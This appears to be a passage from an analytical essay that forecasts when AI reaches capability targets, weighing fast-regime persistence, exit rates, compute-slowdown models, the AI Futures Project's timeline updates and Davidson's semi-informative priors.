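The forecast also depends on the speed of progress after the fast regime ends, which is mostly a guess. In Epoch's newer fit, progress has been 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. With those speeds, the longest wait for 60 points rises from 7.5 years to 10, and the mean wait from 4.3 to 4.9. If progress fell from 15 points a year to 2, the mean would be 6.5 years, and if it stopped, the mean would be infinite. The chance of gaining the 60 points before the fast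 regime ends doesn't depend on the later speed, so a forecaster should publish it along with the mean.

The formula also works if the regime ends in a speed-up. If AI as a whole sped up to 1.9 times the present pace, as Anthropic's models seem to have done on the company's own index, a gain of 60 points would take about 2.1 years.

### What forecasters assume about persistence

Forecasters seldom state an exit rate, but most published extrapolations imply something about τ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and extends the trend of 0.55 units a year to October 2028, for a gain of 1.65 units. This assumes τ is at least three years, though the paper warns that slower growth in compute or AI-assisted research could change the trend. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a scenario for 2030 in which progress slows because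 investors see lower returns and developers run short of energy, chips and data. It compares this to antibiotics, whose rapid discovery from the 1940s to the 1960s slowed once researchers had used up the easy finds.

*METR Time Horizons* considers a case closer to a switching model, in which time horizons double every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, slow down during 2026, and return fully to the old seven-month doubling in 2027. Since f/s is 2 on a logarithmic scale, each fast year puts AI one year further ahead of the old trend, for a total lead of about two years. The post reaches the same figure by comparing the horizons directly.

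Its author's best guess was that the slowdown would come in 2026 or 2027, and it had not come by December 2026. The post also described a scenario in which the fast pace lasted through 2027. Models would then have time horizons of about six months by early 2028, probably enough to double the pace of research inside AI companies. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that something close to this doubling had happened by autumn 2026, more than a year earlier than in the scenario.

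*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) attributes the slowdown to slower growth in compute and dates it using OpenAI's spending projections. In the paper's model, time horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments that also need compute. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of horizons. OpenAI's projections have compute growing at about its old rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under those projections, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than it would have without the slowdown. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins, as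 in the 240-point example.

Whitfill and colleagues have decent but limited evidence for the link between compute and horizons. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in horizons. The relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models, though adjusting for how efficiently they used compute improved the fit. A bigger problem is that the forecasting model leaves out AI labour as a source of faster progress. METR's staff were confident that faster compute growth did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so by late 2026 compute growth and horizon growth looked less closely linked than Whitfill and colleagues had assumed.

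The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, by contrast mostly lets progress speed up. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved their forecasts earlier for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. The faster doubling would shorten the wait by 27%, but only if it lasts until AI reaches the target.

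By August the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple version of this method. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that it would be 20 for the automated coder, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028. Because the doubling time is constant, the calculation leaves out any switch to a faster or slower regime. The group's forecasts are also conditional on developers going as fast as is technically feasible.

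METR's report on Anthropic then changed the group's forecasts considerably. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%. All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff. A linear extrapolation of the recent pace gave July or September 2027, depending on whether it allowed for uncertainty in its inputs. The full model, in which automation speeds up research further, gave a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulations that matched the 1.7-fold estimate.

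The new forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the linear version also leaves out every other kind of slowdown. That omission has a limited effect because the target is so near. With an exit rate of 0.051, the fast regime has only about a 4% chance of ending by September 2027. If it ended immediately and the pace halved, the linear forecast would move to the first half of 2028. The forecast depends more on whether the group has put the target in the right place.

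### Davidson's estimate without a trend

An older method avoids measuring how far AI is from the target level. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what someone should believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

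This is the framework applied earlier to exits from a regime, but here the event is the arrival of AGI. Its four inputs are the date from which to count failed trials, what counts as a trial, the probability that the first trial succeeds, and the number of imaginary successes. Davidson mainly counted from 1956, when the field began. Using calendar years as trials, a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 and one imaginary success, Davidson estimated about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The 1 in 300 came from rough comparisons, such as how long other scientific fields had taken to reach ambitious goals.

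The estimate rose when trials were defined by effort. The central figure was 8% when each 1% increase in total researcher-years counted as a trial, and 15% when each 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run did. After weighting the versions and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson settled on 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

The compute version is where a regime's duration would enter. At fourfold growth a year, compute passes through about 139 increases of 1% annually, compared with about 41 at the pre-2010 rate of 1.5-fold. Ten years therefore contain about 1,390 trials if the fast regime holds and 410 if it ends at once. With one imaginary success, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is approximately

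m/(M + m)

where M is the number of trials that have already failed plus the reciprocal of the first-trial probability. Davidson's central inputs, brought forward to December 2026, make M roughly 11,000. The chance of AGI within ten years is then about 11% if compute keeps growing fast and 3.5% if it slows immediately. With an exit rate of 0.051 it is a little under 10%.

These figures look low beside the AI Futures Project's because the method ignores what AI can already do. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance of it arriving by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. Anyone who also considered what AI models had learned to do in those years would probably have raised their estimate. Davidson offered the estimate as a starting point, and thought extrapolation could be more useful where people can measure progress towards a goal, as they can with the number of transistors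 on a chip. Extrapolation does seem more useful in 2026, at least for targets that can be placed on a scale.

Davidson also warns against using Laplace's rule to predict how long something will last, since a building that has stood for a month probably won't come down after another month. This is another reason to prefer the productivity-based prior's 0.81 for the recent speed-up over the flat prior's 0.40.

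### Whether the scale measures what matters

A gap of 60 points may mean little if a point of ECI has no fixed value. The AI Futures Project ran into this problem with time horizons. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which horizon, if any finite one, would correspond to an automated coder. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind its time-horizon paper wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and often misread a horizon as the length of time an AI can work independently. ECI has a similar problem, since Lifland and colleagues infer that each additional point has recently been increasing AI's contribution to research by a larger factor than the one before.

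A forecaster can use ECI to predict when AI will reach a given level of usefulness even if the relationship between the two is curved, as long as usefulness rises whenever ECI does. AI reaches that level on the day ECI reaches the matching score. But the forecaster has to know that score, and this is usually the largest source of error. If the true gap to that score could be anywhere from 40 to 90 points, the wait in an unbroken fast regime ranges from 2.7 to 6 years, while the choice of prior and history moved the mean for 60 points by only about one year. Errors in the required level matter less for time horizons because they grow exponentially. Misjudging the required horizon by a factor of ten shifts the date by about one year at the fast pace and two at the slow one.

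A distorted scale can also exaggerate the difference between the regimes. Epoch's 90% range for the 2024 speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. If the fast regime ended immediately, a wait of four years at the fast pace would become 5.2 years with a speed-up of 1.3 times, or 12.4 years with a speed-up of 3.1 times. At the low end of the range, a forecaster could almost ignore the regime's duration.

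### Whether nearing the target changes the regime

The formula assumes that f stays the same all the way to the target, which is doubtful if the target is an AI that can do AI research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this case with a capability index that runs from an automated coder at 0 to an AI that surpasses top human experts in every scientific field at 1. Compute doubles every six months, and for the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the top of the index as at the bottom. In this model, the first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. Someone who extrapolated the average pace of the first half would predict that AI reaches the top of the index about a year later than it does.

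The tenfold figure is an assumption of that model, so the result only illustrates the danger. A constant f is probably still a reasonable approximation for a target well short of automated research. For a target beyond that point, it seems better to divide the gap into stretches with different speeds, add up the time for each, and show how the date changes when the later speeds change.

Nearing the target could also provoke a slowdown. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) covered METR's findings in the context of calls for a slowdown, and the AI Futures Project used its own forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause. If governments or companies act only when a dangerous level looks close, the exit rate will be highest just before AI reaches it.

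Suppose that the exit rate is 0.051 for the first three years of the 60-point example and rises to 0.5 in the fourth. The chance of arriving within the fast regime drops from 0.82 to 0.52, but the mean wait rises only from 4.3 to 4.5 years, because only 15 points remain by the fourth year and AI covers them in under two years even at the slow pace. By contrast, a two-year halt adds two years whenever it comes. The exit in the fourth year has a probability of about one in three, so if it were a two-year halt followed by a return to the fast pace, it would add about eight months to the mean wait.
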